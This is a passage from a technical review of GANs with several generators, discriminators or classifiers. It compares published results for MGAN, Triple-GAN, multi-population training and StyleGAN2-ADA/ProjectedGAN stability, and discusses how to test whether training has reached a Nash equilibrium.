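Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, trained a GAN on handwritten digits in two phases. The first phase corrects each network's step for the rotation caused by the interaction between the networks. The second, which starts at epoch 40, looks for weights that lower both losses together. Switching to the second phase gave a lower Fréchet Inception Distance and smaller fluctuations in the losses than continuing with the first phase alone. In an exactly zero-sum game no weights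 can lower both losses, so the second phase can help only if the two losses are not exact opposites.

### MGAN and Triple-GAN

Hoang and colleagues first tested MGAN, with eight generators, on points in a plane that form eight clusters around a circle. A standard GAN collapsed to one cluster, and two other designs reached all eight but kept cycling until training ended. MGAN covered all eight by step 15,000 and continued to cover them.

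Because the clusters are well separated, the best solution of MGAN's objective is for each generator to produce exactly one cluster. The Wasserstein distance between MGAN's samples and the data fell almost to zero and stayed there. Of the early experiments with several networks, this one comes closest to measuring the distance to an equilibrium. However, the Wasserstein distance covers only the generators' combined output, so it does not show whether each generator produced one cluster or whether the discriminator and classifier had settled.

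They also trained four generators with different weights β on the classification term, which rewards generators for being easy to tell apart:

| Weight β | Result with four generators and eight clusters |
|---|---|
| 0 | Samples around one cluster |
| 0.25 | Samples near four clusters |
| 0.5 | All eight clusters |
| 0.75 or 1 | Four increasingly tight clusters |

This result fits poorly with Kadan and Fu's explanation. With β = 0, the coordination edges disappear and the published objective becomes a star of zero-sum links, the kind of game their theorems describe. That version collapsed in this experiment, while the version that worked included the coordination edges, which make the game no longer zero-sum. The comparison is imperfect because the generators used the non-saturating loss throughout and shared most of their weights.

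For images, Hoang and colleagues trained ten generators, the discriminator and the classifier with ordinary Adam. They compared their Inception Scores with published scores for other designs. DCGAN is a standard pair of convolutional networks, D2GAN has two discriminators, and DFM adds an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. ALI is the design with an encoder.

| Model | Networks | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 × 32 |
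|---|---|---|---|
| ALI | 3 | 5.34 | – |
| DCGAN | 2 | 6.40 | 7.89 |
| D2GAN | 3 | 7.15 | 8.25 |
| DFM | 3 | 7.72 | 9.18 |
| MGAN | 12 | 8.33 | 9.32 |
| Real images | – | 11.24 | 25.78 |

MGAN's lead on CIFAR-10 was large for 2017, and it even beat GANs that used labels. Its lead over DFM on ImageNet was about the size of the measurement error. Ten generators beat four, but on ImageNet 32 were not considerably better than ten.

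Training also had problems that the scores don't reflect. One of the ten generators had collapsed by epoch 250. Up to 45% of the generators' units became permanently inactive, a problem Hoang and colleagues fixed by holding one normalisation setting at zero. Training failed completely with one activation function, and another produced good Inception Scores but unrecognisable images. So a high Inception Score does not guarantee good images, let alone an equilibrium.

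Li and colleagues judged Triple-GAN mainly by its classifier. They trained three networks with Adam on data with few labels, repeated each run ten times and compared the error rates with those of Improved-GAN, a two-network design:

| Data | Labels | Triple-GAN | Improved-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 | 4.81% | 16.77% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.91% | 0.93% |
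| House numbers (SVHN) | 1,000 | 5.77% | 8.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 16.99% | 18.63% |

The third network helped most when there were the fewest labels, although with 20 labels the error rates varied by almost five percentage points from run to run. Triple-GAN's Inception Score on CIFAR-10 was 5.08, compared with 3.87 for a version of Improved-GAN.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the design to test their effect. On the house numbers, a classifier trained without the other two networks had an error rate above 10%. Adding the generator and the discriminator lowered it to about 7.8%, and adding the pseudo-discriminative loss, which trains the classifier on generated images, lowered it further to 5.77%. This loss makes the link between classifier and generator neither zero-sum nor a coordination edge. The zero-sum part of the game contributes, but nearly half of the improvement comes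 from a term outside the theory.

Triple-GAN's learning curve oscillated, which Li and colleagues suggest may be due to noisier gradients from the classifier's discrete labels. A rotation among the players would also produce oscillations, and a curve of test errors isn't enough to distinguish the two causes.

### Groups of generators and discriminators

A more recent experiment comes closer to a network zero-sum game with many players. In *Multi-population GAN Training*, Casas and Toutouh (2025) trained groups of three, five or seven generators with the same number of discriminators. The simplest method pairs generators with discriminators at random, trains every pair on the original GAN objective for five epochs, and then pairs them again. Averaged over many pairings, this is roughly a game with a zero-sum link between each generator and each discriminator.

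Casas and Toutouh compared these plain groups with evolutionary methods, which copy the better networks, train the copies and decide which networks survive. Under *full replacement* only the new copies can survive. Under *elitism* the best of the old and new networks do. They used Adam with the same learning rate everywhere and ran each setting 30 times. On MNIST, the median Fréchet Inception Distances (lower is better) were:

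| Method | Groups of 3 | Groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain groups | 48.4 | 46.6 |
| Full replacement, one copy per old network | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| Full replacement, two copies per old network | 45.2 | 44.1 |
| Elitism, one copy per old network | 52.3 | 50.2 |

The paper concludes that full replacement is the best method. But total training time was proportional to the number of copies, so the best-scoring runs had twice as much training as the runs with one copy per network. With one copy each, groups of five improved on plain groups by only 0.5, less than the typical spread between runs. Elitism was clearly worse than doing nothing.

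On four clusters arranged in a circle, full replacement covered 3.5 or 4 clusters in the median run, while plain groups of every size covered only one. Casas and Toutouh call the plain groups' result mode collapse, but they draw all samples from the single best generator at the end. In a game where every discriminator faces every generator, an equilibrium requires only that the generators' *combined* output match the data. Four generators that each produce a different cluster would satisfy that, yet any one of them would still look collapsed. Telling the two cases apart would require looking at samples from the whole group.

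The theory also does not cover the evolutionary methods because they copy networks. When a generator loses the selection, these methods replace its weights with another generator's, which is not a gradient step. Casas and Toutouh measured sample quality and diversity, but did not test whether any network could still gain by changing its own weights.

### Good images from networks that keep moving

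Nowinowski and Krawiec made one of the few measurements of whether a large GAN settles down. They fixed 480 noise vectors and compared the images that a generator makes from them at different checkpoints, from 20% of the way through training to the end. The comparison uses LPIPS, a distance between images based on the features of a trained vision network. They report all results for the averaged generator, which moves more smoothly than the one in training. The table covers two established designs, with and without their penalty that pulls the generator towards its own average:

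| Design and data | Fréchet Inception Distance | Average change between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-ADA, faces | 4.00 | 0.375 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA with penalty, faces | 3.50 | 0.295 |
| ProjectedGAN, faces | 3.90 | 0.470 |
| ProjectedGAN with penalty, faces | 3.15 | 0.411 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, churches | 4.60 | 0.482 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA with penalty, churches | 4.16 | 0.358 |
| ProjectedGAN, churches | 2.11 | 0.513 |
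| ProjectedGAN with penalty, churches | 1.91 | 0.472 |

In each design, the penalty improved the images and made them more stable during training. Without it, a noise vector that gave one face early in StyleGAN2-ADA's training gave a very different face later. ProjectedGAN scored better than StyleGAN2-ADA on both datasets, even though its images changed more.

This shows that the weights had not settled, and a theorem about the last iterate of the weights concerns whether they settle. The distribution of images may not have kept changing, though, because a generator can swap which noise vector gives which face and still produce the same mix of faces overall.

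Image scores can depend heavily on the network used to compute them. Nowinowski and Krawiec also computed random-FID, which replaces the trained network behind the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) with an untrained one. StyleGAN2-ADA and ProjectedGAN have almost the same ordinary FID on faces (4.00 and 3.90), but their random-FID values are 1.6 and 79. The penalty lowered ProjectedGAN's random-FID to 14 but made training 51–59% slower for these two designs.

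### Where GANs are used now

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, have replaced GANs as the main tool for generating images. The many steps require a lot of computation. Nowinowski and Krawiec describe a common remedy, distilling the diffusion model into a GAN. A generator learns to produce in one or a few steps what the diffusion model produces in many, and a discriminator keeps the results realistic.

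The simplest form of this has only two players, because the diffusion model is already trained and its weights stay fixed. Adding a loss that pulls the generator towards the diffusion model's images would keep a zero-sum game zero-sum, as weight decay would, because the loss depends only on the generator. The graph then has a single link, so a two-player theory is enough. Adversarial training did not come back into use through GANs with many networks, which were Kadan and Fu's reason for studying larger graphs.

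### Testing for an equilibrium

A steady loss is weak evidence of an equilibrium. In the original GAN, if the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample, the objective is −1.39 whatever the generator produces. A discriminator that is too weak to learn anything therefore gives the same flat curve as a perfect generator.

Checking the gradients is a better test of equilibrium. Foglia and colleagues did this for three small networks that together solve an equation from fluid dynamics, each minimising the error in its own region of space. They stopped the first phase of training once the root-mean-square gradient of every network's own loss was below 0.01, which took 35.5 steps on average over ten runs. They point out that this tests only a first-order condition, which the one-weight Wasserstein GAN can meet at a point that is not an equilibrium. For their GAN, they report only the image score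 and the loss curves.

The most direct test for a Nash equilibrium is to freeze all the networks except one, train that one further, and see how much it gains. None of the three standard GANs that Farnia and Ozdaglar tested this way passed. Hoang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Casas and Toutouh do not report such a test for several networks. For MGAN, the test would have to treat each of the two blocks of shared weights as one player.

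One could add up the players' gains from such a test, as in the total gain defined earlier for concave games. For neural networks, the sum would only be a lower bound on the true total gain. An improvement in either network shows that the GAN was not at an equilibrium, but a lack of improvement may only mean that the extra training got stuck.
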